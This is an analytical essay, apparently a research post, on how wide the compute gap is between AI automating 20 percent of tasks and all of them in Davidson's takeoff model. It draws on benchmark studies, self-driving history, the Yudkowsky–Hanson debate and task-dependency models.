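In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson lists reasons why some tasks may need more compute to automate than others. A model needs less compute to learn a task that resembles its pre-training text, or one for which people have left plenty of examples. Programmers publish huge amounts of code, but few managers write down how they calmed an angry supplier. Tasks whose answers are easy to check suit reinforcement learning. A robot can practise in a simulator millions of times, but this only helps if the skill carries over to real warehouses with wet floors and dented boxes. Long tasks may also need more compute than short ones, though the evidence on length alone is mixed.

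Davidson also mentions reliability, and contrasts driving with drafting an email. An email assistant that gets nine drafts in ten right is useful because the sender reads each draft before it goes out, but a car that gets only nine junctions in ten right is useless.

We can estimate the compute needed for reliability from the S-shaped curves that relate benchmark scores to compute. On a curve with slope k, going from 90 to 99 percent takes about 2.4/k OOMs, and each further "nine" (99.9 percent, then 99.99) takes about 2.3/k. The benchmarks discussed earlier imply slopes from about 0.85 to 3.7, so each nine takes between 0.6 and 2.8 OOMs. A task that needs 99.99 percent reliability would then take 2 to 8 OOMs more compute than an equally difficult one that needs 90 percent. This is an extrapolation, since the curves come from scores well below 99 percent, but it shows that reliability alone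 could account for a gap as wide as Davidson's.

Some of these differences come from obstacles other than compute, such as missing data. If nobody has recorded how a job is done, a bigger training run may not make up for the missing examples, but collecting them could make the job easy for AI without any increase in compute. An estimate of the gap in 2020-FLOP can include such obstacles only by treating them as if enough compute would overcome them.

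The compute needed to learn a task also differs from the compute needed to do it. Davidson's central estimate for running an AI is 1e15 2020-FLOP per second at the 20 percent mark and 1e17 for AGI, a spread of 2 OOMs. This is half the spread in training compute, as Chinchilla scaling implies. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, suggests a much larger spread between reasoning and dexterous physical work, but his figures are rough and cover only the compute for running an AI.

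### The curve in Davidson's model

Davidson's simulations need a compute requirement for every level of automation between 0 and 100 percent. He doesn't estimate each one. The model's code calculates them all from the AGI training requirement R and the gap G, using the seventh root of the gap:

u = G^(1/7)

With a gap of 1e4, u is about 3.73, or 0.57 OOM. The code then divides R by a power of u for each level:

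| Share of tasks | Formula | Requirement if R = 1e36 and G = 1e4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | R | 1e36 |
| 50 percent | R / u^4 | 5.2e33 |
| 20 percent | R / u^7 | 1e32 |
| 10 percent | R / u^8.5 | 1.4e31 |
| 5 percent | R / u^9.5 | 3.7e30 |
| Start of automation | R / u^10.5 | 1e30 |

Between these points, the code draws straight lines on a logarithmic scale. The share of tasks automated rises by 10 percentage points per OOM over the first 20 percent of tasks, which takes 2 OOMs, then by 17.5 points per OOM over the next 30 percent and 22 over the last half. Davidson chose this shape because he expected each OOM to unlock more tasks than the one before, as AI moved on from doing very little.

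The curve never flattens near the top, so the model has no tail of hard tasks. The last 10 percent of tasks takes 0.46 OOM of effective FLOP, and the last 1 percent takes less than 0.05. Someone who expects a tail can choose a larger gap, but the code then stretches the whole curve rather than only the top.

### How a harder tail makes early tasks easier

A critic who examined the code objects to this stretching. Suppose you decide the hardest tasks need reinforcement learning on a huge scale, so you add 3 OOMs to the AGI requirement. Your estimate for the 20 percent mark hasn't changed, so you also widen the gap by 3 OOMs. R is now 1e39, G is 1e7, and u is exactly 10.

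Making the last tasks harder lowers the requirement for 5 percent automation from 3.7e30 to 3.2e29 effective FLOP, about a twelfth of what it was. Davidson assumes that investors sharply increase spending on AI once it can automate about 6 percent of tasks. With these changes, the simulation reaches that point about two and a half years earlier.

The critic proposes a formula that leaves the early tasks alone:

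- 50 percent: 0.00508 × R + 0.99492 × R/G
- 20 percent: R/G
- 10 percent: 0.139 × R/G
- 5 percent: 0.0373 × R/G
- start of automation: 0.01 × R/G

With Davidson's original numbers, this gives the same requirements as his own code. The two differ only when someone changes R or G.

| Share of tasks | Both formulas, original numbers | Davidson's formula, 3 OOMs added | Critic's formula, 3 OOMs added |
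|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 3.7e30 | 3.2e29 | 3.7e30 |
| 20 percent | 1e32 | 1e32 | 1e32 |
| 50 percent | 5.2e33 | 1e35 | 5.1e36 |
| 100 percent | 1e36 | 1e39 | 1e39 |

The critic's formula fixes the early tasks but still doesn't describe a tail, because it moves the 50 percent mark up by 3 OOMs along with the 100 percent mark. That makes half of all work much harder, not just the last few tasks. If only the last 5 percent were harder, the 50 percent mark would stay at 5.2e33 and the 95 percent mark at about 6e35. AI would automate 95 percent of tasks on Davidson's original schedule and then need more than 3 further OOMs of effective FLOP to finish.

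Davidson has some justification for linking the two ends, because if tasks lie close together above the 20 percent mark, they probably lie close together below it too. He made the stretch below 20 percent half as wide as the one above it for a practical reason, although his best guess was that it should be as wide or wider. With an AGI requirement of 1e30 FLOP and a gap of 4 OOMs, equal widths would put the 1 percent mark at about 1e22 FLOP. Developers had already exceeded that level by a factor of several hundred, yet AI was earning far less than the $500 billion a year that 1 percent of tasks would be worth.

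He suspected that the exact shape of the curve mattered much less than the width of the gap, and suggested trying other shapes, such as a log-normal distribution. That is reasonable if we already know the width. But the shape also affects the width, because it determines how much the estimate changes when we move from "virtually all" tasks to all of them.

### How literally to take 100 percent

Korinek and Suh treat automation as a frontier that moves through a distribution of tasks, ordered by the compute a machine needs to perform them. In one version, the distribution has an upper limit because human brains have finite computing power, and AI reaches full automation when the frontier gets to that limit. In the other version there is no limit, so some tasks always remain for people.

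The table shows how much the gap depends on the choice of curve. All three curves share Davidson's 20 and 50 percent marks. The middle column replaces his curve with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the log-normal distribution he suggested. In the last column, each OOM automates 24 percent of the remaining tasks. Korinek and Suh use this kind of distribution, called a Pareto distribution, for the scenario in which automation continues much as it has in the past.

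| Share of tasks | Davidson's curve | Bell curve | Same fraction of the rest per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.7 OOMs above the 20 percent mark | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 90 percent | 3.5 | 4.3 | 7.6 |
| 99 percent | 4.0 | 6.5 | 16 |
| 99.9 percent | 4.0 | 8.0 | 24 |
| 100 percent | 4.0 | no limit | no limit |

We could not distinguish these curves using evidence about AI that can do half of all tasks, yet they differ by up to 12 OOMs at 99 percent. The last column is hard to believe in full, since human brains do all of these tasks after a lifetime of learning that takes roughly 1e24 FLOP. Machine learning methods from 2020 may need far more FLOP than a brain, but an endless tail would require that difference to grow without limit. The bell curve is more plausible, and using 99.9 percent instead of 99 percent widens its gap by 1.6 OOMs.

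Under Davidson's earnings weights, a task that brought in one dollar of every 10,000 earned shouldn't hold back AGI, even if no AI can do it. But he doesn't give a cutoff for "virtually all" tasks, so one reader may take it to mean 95 percent and another 99.9 percent.

### How uneven AI is at real work

Benchmarks for different fields give some idea of how wide the distribution is. In 2025, METR applied its time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks, estimating how long each problem takes a person and fitting a curve to published scores. The best models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on software, mathematics and science questions. Their time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that required operating a computer by reading the screen or web page and clicking.

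Two ways of converting that difference into compute give different results. Whitfill and colleagues' slope implies 2.2 OOMs for each tenfold increase in time horizon, so a difference of 40 to 100 times corresponds to 3.5 to 4.4 OOMs. METR also found that computer use was improving at a similar rate but about two years behind, which corresponds to 2 to 3.4 OOMs if effective compute grows by 1.0 to 1.7 OOMs a year.

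Both figures may overstate the need for compute. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the two computer-use benchmarks, traced 75 percent of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which developers might fix with better tools or some targeted training. Comparing the two fields also mixes easy and hard work. According to *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, people needed a median of about 112 seconds for the OSWorld tasks and succeeded on about 73 percent of them, while the best AI systems of the time scored a little over 40 percent. Yet AI could already find information in long texts that would take most people days to read.

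METR's nine benchmarks cover only a small part of the economy. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks barely test. METR also suspects that researchers build benchmarks in fields where they expect quick progress, which would leave out the slowest fields. METR expects time horizons across all valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. At Whitfill and colleagues' slope, a range of three orders of magnitude would correspond to 6.6 orders of magnitude of compute.

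*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI project, is one of two tests from autumn 2025 that use work people had been paid to do, or close copies of it. Its tasks are based on the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who had 14 years of experience on average. Experts compared the models' finished work with a professional's and rated the best model's work as good or better in just under half of cases. Scores were rising roughly in a straight line over time.

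*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, including animation, architecture and game development. People judged whether a client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects.

Both tests compare AI with a paid human and covered models from the same year, so we can put the two scores on one S-shaped curve. Going from 2.5 to 48 percent is a rise of 3.6 in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of success). With slopes between 0.85 and 3.7, that is a difference of 1 to 4 OOMs between the two kinds of work. The estimate is crude because the freelance projects often required video, audio or 3D models, which the agents' tools handled badly, and because it is hard to tell from a score near zero how far away success is. Newer models should do better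 on both tests, but a year's progress doesn't remove the gap between the two scores.

### Crashing waves or rising tides

The largest study of this kind suggests a smaller spread, at least for mainly text-based work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the research group MIT FutureTech, started from the US government's list of tasks in each occupation and kept the tasks in which a language model might save at least 10 percent of a worker's time, about 63 percent of the total. GPT-5 wrote realistic examples of these tasks, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them.

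People with at least six months of experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9 without knowing that an AI had written them. A 7 meant a manager would accept the work without edits. The published data include more than 60,000 ratings of answers to 12,078 examples covering 6,648 tasks. Across all the models, 60 percent of answers scored at least 7, and 27 percent were better than an average worker's.

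A new study compared two ways automation might spread. In a "crashing wave", AI goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on tasks of a certain length, then does the same with longer ones. In a "rising tide", it improves on tasks of all lengths at once. METR's data look like waves, since a task ten times as long cuts a model's chance of success from 50 to about 25 percent. In the new study, the same increase in length cut it from 60 to about 53 percent, and newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks.

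Success rates also varied little between fields, from 49.8 percent for legal work to 69.0 percent for text tasks in installation, maintenance and repair, a difference of about 0.8 in log-odds. The best models went from 60 to 70 percent on 90-minute tasks between spring 2024 and autumn 2025, a gain of about 0.35 in log-odds a year. Legal work was therefore about 2.3 years behind repair work, or 2.3 to 3.9 OOMs of effective compute at 1.0 to 1.7 OOMs a year. Because success rates rise slowly, a small spread between fields corresponds to a wide gap in compute.

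The trend in success rates is a poor guide to the width of the whole gap. If we treat the success rate as the share of tasks that AI can do, then at 0.35 a year, going from 20 to 90 percent takes about ten years, which would imply a gap of 10 to 17 OOMs. But the same trend run backwards puts the 20 percent mark in early 2019, when GPT-2 could barely write a few plausible sentences, so the trend can't have held for that long.

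If AI automates work like a rising tide, much of the difficulty lies within tasks rather than between them. AI can already do most kinds of text work some of the time, and now needs to fail less often. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If that trend continues, they project success rates of 88 to 97 percent by 2030 at the lowest acceptable standard, and near-perfect success at average-worker quality by about 2035. They treat this as an upper bound on the speed of progress, since developers may not be able to keep increasing compute at the same rate.

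The study probably understates the tail. Every example had to be self-contained and fit in about 150 words, and the models could reply with at most 700 words. This leaves out work that depends on opening files, using software or dealing with the same people for months. Noise in the human ratings also makes easy and hard tasks look more alike than they are. Finally, the study excluded the 37 percent of tasks in which a language model seemed unlikely to help. Many of these are mostly physical, but Davidson counts the thinking involved in physical work as cognitive, so the excluded tasks may include some of the hardest.

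### Driverless cars

Driving shows how long the last part of a single task can take. In 1995, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 98 percent of the way, while they worked the accelerator and brakes. In 2005, five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Google started its self-driving project in 2009. The project became Waymo, which began charging for rides near Phoenix in December 2018, mostly with a trained driver at the wheel, and opened driverless rides to the public there in October 2020.

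The first paid service came 23 years after the drive across the country, and driverless rides opened to the public two years later. For most of that time, cars could do nearly all the driving, but this saved almost nothing in wages because someone still had to sit behind the wheel. By Davidson's definition, AI could not readily perform the task then.

METR's figures for Tesla's driver-assistance software suggest that reliability is improving slowly. The time between failures doubled about every 20 months, compared with every 2 to 6 months for time horizons in software and mathematics. At that rate, a tenfold improvement takes 5.5 years, and a car that needs help once a day would take more than 16 years to need it only once in a thousand days.

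The history of self-driving cars is better evidence that a tail of hard tasks exists than of how many OOMs it spans. Engineers also had to wait for cheaper sensors, detailed maps and permission from regulators. The software has to run on a computer inside the car, which limits the size of the model, so developers couldn't scale up compute as freely as language model developers did. Occasional mistakes have more severe consequences in driving than in most paid tasks. Surgery and air traffic control are exceptions, but a colleague sees most office work and can correct it.

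### Does full automation have to wait for the tail?

Companies can often change the work so that AI doesn't have to handle the hard cases. Waymo started in dry suburbs with wide roads, and it employs people who advise its cars remotely when they get stuck. A warehouse can put barcodes on its boxes so that a robot doesn't need to recognise them. Davidson notes that AI may let organisations restructure a whole job so that the steps it can't do become unnecessary. He also accepts the objection that his model omits this. In the model, the compute needed for a task depends only on the task, but in practice, automating one step often standardises the next and makes it easier to automate.

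If he included this effect, the requirement for the hardest tasks would fall during the years after AI reached 20 percent. A slow crossing would give companies more time to reorganise, which would partly close a wide gap and make very slow takeoffs less likely. A very fast crossing would leave them no time, so AI would have to do the hard tasks as they are, and very fast takeoffs would become less likely too.

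AI can also help to finish the tail by speeding up research. In Davidson's model, AI's contribution to software research starts growing faster than human research effort once AI can do about a quarter of the tasks, and by the time of AGI, software efficiency is doubling every few months or faster. The gap is no narrower in OOMs, but the last OOMs, where the tail lies, take much less time than the first. A tail of 3 extra OOMs could therefore widen the gap a lot but delay AGI only a little, provided the AI that exists by then can do most of the research.

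The economy may change dramatically even if the tail of hard tasks is not automated. Davidson points out that if machines do 90 percent of tasks, people can concentrate on the remaining tenth and total output can rise about tenfold, given enough machines. But the remaining tasks then become more valuable, as health care and education have while farming has shrunk. A task that brought in 0.1 percent of earnings in 2020 could occupy a large part of the workforce once AI does nearly everything else. Korinek and Suh simulate a burst of automation followed by a long tail. In their simulation, wages collapse at first, then recover and grow with output once enough capital has accumulated to make human labour scarce again.

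Earnings from 2020 may therefore be the wrong weights for the last tasks to be automated. Under those weights, we can ignore a rare, difficult task when deciding whether AI can do "virtually all" tasks, even if most people do that task for a living by then. But a tail of hard tasks still matters under the 2020 weights if it includes a fair amount of ordinary paid work. The tests of real work suggest that it does, since tasks that differ mainly in format, tools or reliability can already be 2 to 4 OOMs of effective FLOP apart.

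## Whether general ability arrives at a threshold

A tail of hard tasks widens the gap only if tasks differ a lot in how much ability they require, and they may differ less than they appear to. Someone who learns quickly and reasons well can learn to draft contracts, diagnose patients or plan experiments. If most paid work draws on one general ability, a small increase in that ability near the required level will take AI from doing hardly any of that work to doing nearly all of it. In that case, 20 percent automation and full automation would require similar amounts of compute.

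### The argument for a narrow gap

For general ability to arrive at a threshold, most valuable tasks have to require the same ability, such as forming an accurate picture of an unfamiliar situation and working out how to change it. Each task also has to need some minimum of that ability, below which the result is worthless, as a contract with a wrong clause often is. That minimum has to be about the same for nearly every task.

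The width of the gap depends on that last condition, and there is a decent case for it. Paid work in 2020 consisted of tasks that people could do, and people's brains are nearly alike. Ordinary software already does much of the work that needs far less ability than a human has. The remaining tasks may therefore lie in a narrow band around human level. If they all needed between 3e35 and 1e36 2020-FLOP of training, the gap would be about half an OOM.

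### One ability or many

In 2008, on their shared blog Overcoming Bias, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about whether such an ability exists. Hanson treated intelligence as an average over many mental skills. He thought a capable mind holds a huge stock of facts, tools and habits, which its builders must add piece by piece. He admired Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. In a 2011 post he joked that we might as well posit a general quality called "betterness" and wait for a theory of it to improve everything at once.

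Yudkowsky thought a mind's architecture mattered far more than its content. He argued that our ancestors weren't selected for skill at chess or nuclear physics, yet humans learned both with the same kind of brain, so the machinery for learning skills must be general. A developer who found the few insights behind that machinery wouldn't need to add skills one at a time, because the system would learn them itself.

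Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky was estimating training compute, but their views suggest different sizes for the FLOP gap. If Hanson is right, the gap would be wide, because developers need separate compute for each of thousands of skills, and the skills that need the most arrive long after those that need the least. If Yudkowsky is right, it would be narrow, because the same compute produces most of those skills.

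In 2017, Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence that a simple general method beats accumulated content, because it learned from the rules alone and overtook programs that had studied human games. Hanson replied that success at one well-defined game is weak evidence about how many tools a mind needs for most jobs. Language models have since given both of them some support. One architecture with one main training objective learned to translate, write code and answer legal questions, as Yudkowsky would expect. But it had to train on a large part of everything people have written, which looks like the accumulated content Hanson considered important.

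Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), restated the threshold view in 2022. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that questions about how the world works and which actions would change it have something like a single answer, so hard enough training pushes different systems towards the same general reasoning. Soares described a "sharp left turn", in which some team's AI starts to generalise well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology. He thought the AI probably wouldn't need explicit training for its greatest feats, just as humans reached the Moon without evolving to build rockets.

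### Davidson's reply

Davidson discusses MIRI's view at the end of his report. The usual evidence for it is the sudden success of humans compared with chimpanzees, and the usual objection is that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology. As Astral Codex Ten recounts, Davidson tries to get around this objection by imagining that evolution had been selecting for speed all along. It produced cheetahs and falcons, and then humans, who are slow but went on to build cars and rockets. The jump would then have been in speed, the quality evolution was selecting for.

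Davidson concludes that he would be two to three times as likely to see such evidence if a new technique could make AI improve orders of magnitude faster within a few months. This is a modest update, which would raise a 5 percent probability to about 12 percent. He also points out that nobody has observed this hypothetical evolution, that it would be a single example, and that AI research works differently from evolution. He therefore leaves his distribution for the gap roughly unchanged.

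Astral Codex Ten questions whether the scenario is about the FLOP gap. A new paradigm could arrive at any level of compute and might reduce the FLOP needed for a given result. In Davidson's accounting, this would count as a jump in the software multiplier. AI could then cross a gap of 4 OOMs in months, so the sudden arrival of general ability doesn't prove that the gap is narrow.

### Do scores on different tests move together?

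If one ability drives performance on every test, models that do well on one should do well on the others. Researchers check this with principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much as possible of the variation between models. A single sum would account for 100 percent of the variation if all scores rose and fell together, and about 10 percent if there were ten unrelated tests.

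Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The main component accounts for about half the variance and has only positive weights. A second, much smaller component separates models that are good at operating computers but worse at vision and advanced mathematics from those with the opposite profile. The five highest-scoring models on it are all versions of Claude, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI. Epoch considers this component borderline significant.

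*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) both find one dominant factor that explains a larger share of the variance. Krakauer compares his result with an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac and with human intelligence tests, where a single factor typically explains 40 to 60 percent.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variance on the main factor |
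|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66 percent |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Created since 2023 | About 50 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90 |

Part of this pattern exists because newer models score higher on almost everything, which makes any two tests look related. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations.

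Krakauer handles this by removing a straight-line time trend from each benchmark. The trend accounts for 47 to 72 percent of the variation in individual scores, and removing it lowers the main factor's share of variance from 90 to 77 percent. So models that are unusually good for their date on one test still tend to be unusually good on the others. He also suggests that the factor has weakened since reasoning models appeared, from 92 percent of variance to 64, but the later figure comes from only four models.

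His evidence for specialised abilities beneath the general one is also weaker than it looks. After he removes the main factor, the remaining scores have an average correlation of −0.24. But when five tests contribute almost equally to a factor, removing it forces the average to about −0.25, whatever abilities the models have. The correlations between particular pairs of tests are more informative. Competition mathematics scores still correlate with graduate-level science scores, and scores on simple word problems still correlate with scores on short programming exercises.

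Epoch describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, there is a single underlying ability, and developers can only improve that ability. In the "contingent" world, abilities are unrelated, but developers work on each one separately because customers want them all. Epoch sees Claude's distinctive profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries is stronger evidence, although reinforcement learning on that data might still generalise well.

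### One factor, two very different gaps

Even in the deep world, the gap could be wide. Correlations measure how scores vary around their averages and leave out the averages, which contain most of the information about how hard each task is.

Suppose that a single ability determines every score, that it rises with effective compute, and that all tasks follow the S-shaped curve that fits benchmark scores, with a slope of 2:

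ln(score / (1 − score)) = 2 × (x − m)

As before, x is effective compute in OOMs, and m is the value of x at which the score on a task is 50 percent. In economy A, the easiest task has m = 31.75 and the hardest has m = 32.25. In economy B, the easiest has m = 30 and the hardest has m = 34.

| Effective compute | A, easiest task | A, hardest task | B, easiest task | B, hardest task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
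| 1e30 | 3 percent | 1 percent | 50 percent | 0.03 percent |
| 1e31 | 18 | 8 | 88 | 0.2 |
| 1e32 | 62 | 38 | 98 | 2 |
| 1e33 | 92 | 82 | 99.8 | 12 |
| 1e34 | 99 | 97 | 99.97 | 50 |

The log-odds of success rise by exactly 2 per OOM in every column, so the correlation between tasks in log-odds is 1 in both economies, and one component explains all the variance. But the easiest and hardest tasks reach 90 percent success 0.5 OOM apart in economy A and 4 OOMs apart in economy B.

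Epoch's component analysis uses log-odds, so it can't distinguish the two economies. Rank correlations can't either, because they are also 1 in both. Correlations between the raw percentages do differ, at 0.98 in A and 0.44 in B, because B's easy task is almost finished before there is much progress on its hard task. Krakauer's average raw correlation of 0.82 therefore suggests that his benchmarks have fairly similar thresholds. But that similarity may only reflect how researchers choose benchmarks, so the thresholds of paid tasks could still be far apart.

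### Do abilities appear suddenly?

If there is a threshold, performance should also jump as models get larger. Jason Wei and colleagues collected apparent examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if larger models have it, smaller models lack it, and extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it.

GPT-3 models, for example, could barely add three-digit numbers until training compute reached about 2e22 FLOP. Adding four- or five-digit numbers took about 3e23. Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences took 2.5e24, with Google's PaLM. Among the listed abilities that needed only a few examples in the prompt, recognising toxic comments had the lowest threshold, at about 1.3e22. The examples span 2.3 OOMs. Even taken at face value, they suggest that individual tasks have thresholds but not that all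 tasks share one.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that most of the apparent jumps in ability come from the scoring. On the BIG-Bench collection, more than 92 percent of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing measures. If a model gets each of an answer's five parts right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^5. As p rises smoothly from 0.5 to 0.9, the score goes from 3 to 59 percent. When the researchers gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, the jump became a smooth improvement.

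This reply matters less for automation than for benchmarks, because employers often need the whole answer to be right. But all-or-nothing scoring also makes tasks of different lengths reach their thresholds at different levels of compute. To finish a 10-step task half the time, a model can fail at most 6.7 percent of steps, compared with 0.7 percent for a 100-step task. If each OOM of effective compute halved the error rate per step, the longer task would become possible 3.3 OOMs after the shorter one, even if the model were equally good at the steps of both.

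Whether progress looks sudden also depends on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has steps of known size. Raising the chance of beating a rival from 50 to 73 percent, and then to 88 percent, adds about the same log-odds each time, but not necessarily the same amount of ability. The relevant scale for the FLOP gap is the share of paid work that AI can do, so a jump on any other scale is evidence of a threshold only if it also appears on that one.

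### How uneven are the strongest models?

Averages across benchmarks can hide abilities that a model lacks. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, looked for such gaps by adapting the tests psychologists use on people. They define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divide cognition into ten domains worth 10 points each.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
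|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The domains didn't improve together, as they should have if one ability drove them all. Reasoning gained 7 points and mathematics gained 6, while three domains gained nothing. Some of the unevenness comes from product design, since the GPT-4 that Hendrycks and colleagues scored couldn't process images or sound. The complete failure to store new memories is more serious, because an employee who forgets each day's instructions can't do most jobs. The researchers note that developers partly hide this weakness by giving models very long inputs, but warn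 that this is expensive and won't scale to work that depends on weeks of experience.

Uneven ability across domains can be evidence for or against a threshold. Suppose each paid task needs four of the ten domains, and every combination is worth the same amount. AI that has mastered seven domains can do 35 of the 210 combinations, or 17 percent. With eight domains it can do 33 percent, with nine 60 percent, and with ten 100 percent. In this example, going from about 20 percent to full automation requires mastering only the last three domains.

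Supplying one missing ability could therefore make a great deal of work automatable at once, as the threshold argument predicts. But the gap would still be wide if the last three domains arrived several OOMs apart, and the scores can't show how far apart they will arrive. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that their scores don't directly predict automation. As of August 2026, their website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

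Newer models are uneven too. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten of them, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, three adapted psychological tests. In one, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens without revisiting those that can't contain any. On one version of this test, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when a text description accompanied the picture, although the text added no new information. People, by contrast, solved 81 percent of abstract pattern puzzles shown as pictures and about 44 percent of those presented as text.

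For eight of the ten models, the conditions that people found hard were no harder than the rest, or were easier. This weakens the argument that all paid tasks lie in a narrow band of difficulty for AI because they do for humans. But the other two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, matched the human pattern about as well as people match each other. If the strongest models keep becoming more like us in what they find difficult, the argument would regain some force. The comparison is tentative because the human sample was only 11 people.

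### What would favour each side

Epoch proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, which models haven't trained on, and checking whether its scores follow the general component. A close match would favour the deep world. The three psychological tests come close to such a benchmark, but their results conflict. Across the ten models, their combined score had a correlation of 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, but scores on the picture puzzles alone had a correlation of only 0.09. Developers also rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders can't be sure which tests are unusual.

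Learning a new occupation would be a better test. If a model could learn one unfamiliar job after another from manuals and a few weeks of feedback, without its developer buying training data for each, that would support Yudkowsky's view. Hanson's view would gain support if models kept needing separate data for each field and first mastered the fields where developers had spent the most.

Neither result would show how far apart the easiest and hardest jobs are. Evidence for a narrow gap would require many unrelated kinds of work to become automatable while effective compute grew by less than about 1 OOM. A wide gap would look more likely if models kept improving at everything together but some ordinary jobs stayed out of reach after 3 or 4 OOMs of further growth.

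## Why partial automation of jobs may come late

Even if some tasks need far more compute than others, the gap could be narrow because a job is made up of subtasks that depend on each other. When a company hands a few of them to AI, someone has to prepare the inputs, check the outputs and fit the results back into the rest of the job. If this work costs more than the automation saves until AI can do nearly the whole job, AI can't "readily perform" even the easy subtasks before then, and the compute needed for 20 percent automation is closer to the compute needed for full automation.

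Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* gives the example of a presentation, which involves learning about the topic, planning the talk, writing it, checking it for errors and delivering it. Suppose an AI can write a good presentation, but only from a plan in a particular format. Someone then has to produce that plan, which may take as long as writing the slides.

When AI can write slides but can't do the research, planning and checking, the extra work of handing tasks between people and AI cancels the saving, so slide-writing doesn't yet pass Davidson's "readily perform" test. Once AI can do the other subtasks too, most of the handovers disappear and all of the subtasks start to count at about the same time. Handovers delay the 100 percent mark much less than the 20 percent mark, because an AI that does the whole job doesn't need anyone to reformat its work halfway through.

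### A model with 100 tasks

Davidson illustrates the argument in a footnote with 100 low-level tasks, which AI becomes able to do one at a time in random order. Each high-level task, such as giving a presentation, needs 90 of the 100. Companies can't automate any part of a high-level task until AI can do 80 of the 90.

If a high-level task needs m of the 100 low-level tasks, AI becomes able to do the k-th of them, on average, at position

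k × 101 / (m + 1)

With m = 90, the 80th falls at position 88.8 and the 90th at 99.9. Partial automation therefore starts at about the 89th low-level task and finishes at about the 100th, and an AI that can do only 79 of the 100 automates nothing.

The table varies both numbers. Its last column assumes that AI becomes technically able to do the low-level tasks along the curve in Davidson's simulations, where the 20 and 100 percent marks are 4 OOMs apart.

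| Low-level tasks needed | AI must do this many first | Partial automation starts at | Full automation at | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 88 | 97.7 | 99.9 | 0.1 OOM |
| 90 | 80 | 88.8 | 99.9 | 0.5 |
| 90 | 45 | 49.9 | 99.9 | 2.3 |
| 90 | 18 | 20.0 | 99.9 | 4.0 |
| 45 | 40 | 87.8 | 98.8 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 8 | 80.8 | 90.9 | 0.5 |

For the average high-level task, the effective FLOP gap depends almost entirely on the share of the task that AI must be able to do before partial automation is worthwhile. The gap is 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) if that share is 80 out of 90, and 2.3 OOMs if it is half. If AI needs to do only a fifth, the barrier has no effect and the gap is the full 4 OOMs.

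Across the whole economy, the size of the gap depends on how many low-level tasks each high-level task needs. If each needs 90 of the 100, any two share at least 80, so they all reach the threshold between the 80th and 90th low-level task. If each needs only 9, two of them may share none, and some reach the threshold long before others. In an economy of many equally valuable high-level tasks, AI does a fifth of the work by about the 72nd low-level task if each needs 9, and by about the 88th if each needs 90. The distance from there to the 100th is 1.3 OOMs in the first case and 0.5 in the second. A very narrow gap therefore requires jobs to have most of their subtasks in common, which is more likely if they draw on one general ability.

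The result also depends on the assumption that AI learns low-level tasks in a random order. AI tends to learn related tasks together, such as reading, writing and fixing code. If a fifth of jobs required only the 20 easiest low-level tasks, AI would fully automate those jobs early, and the gap would be 4 OOMs no matter how hard it was to partially automate the other jobs.

### How suitable tasks are spread across jobs

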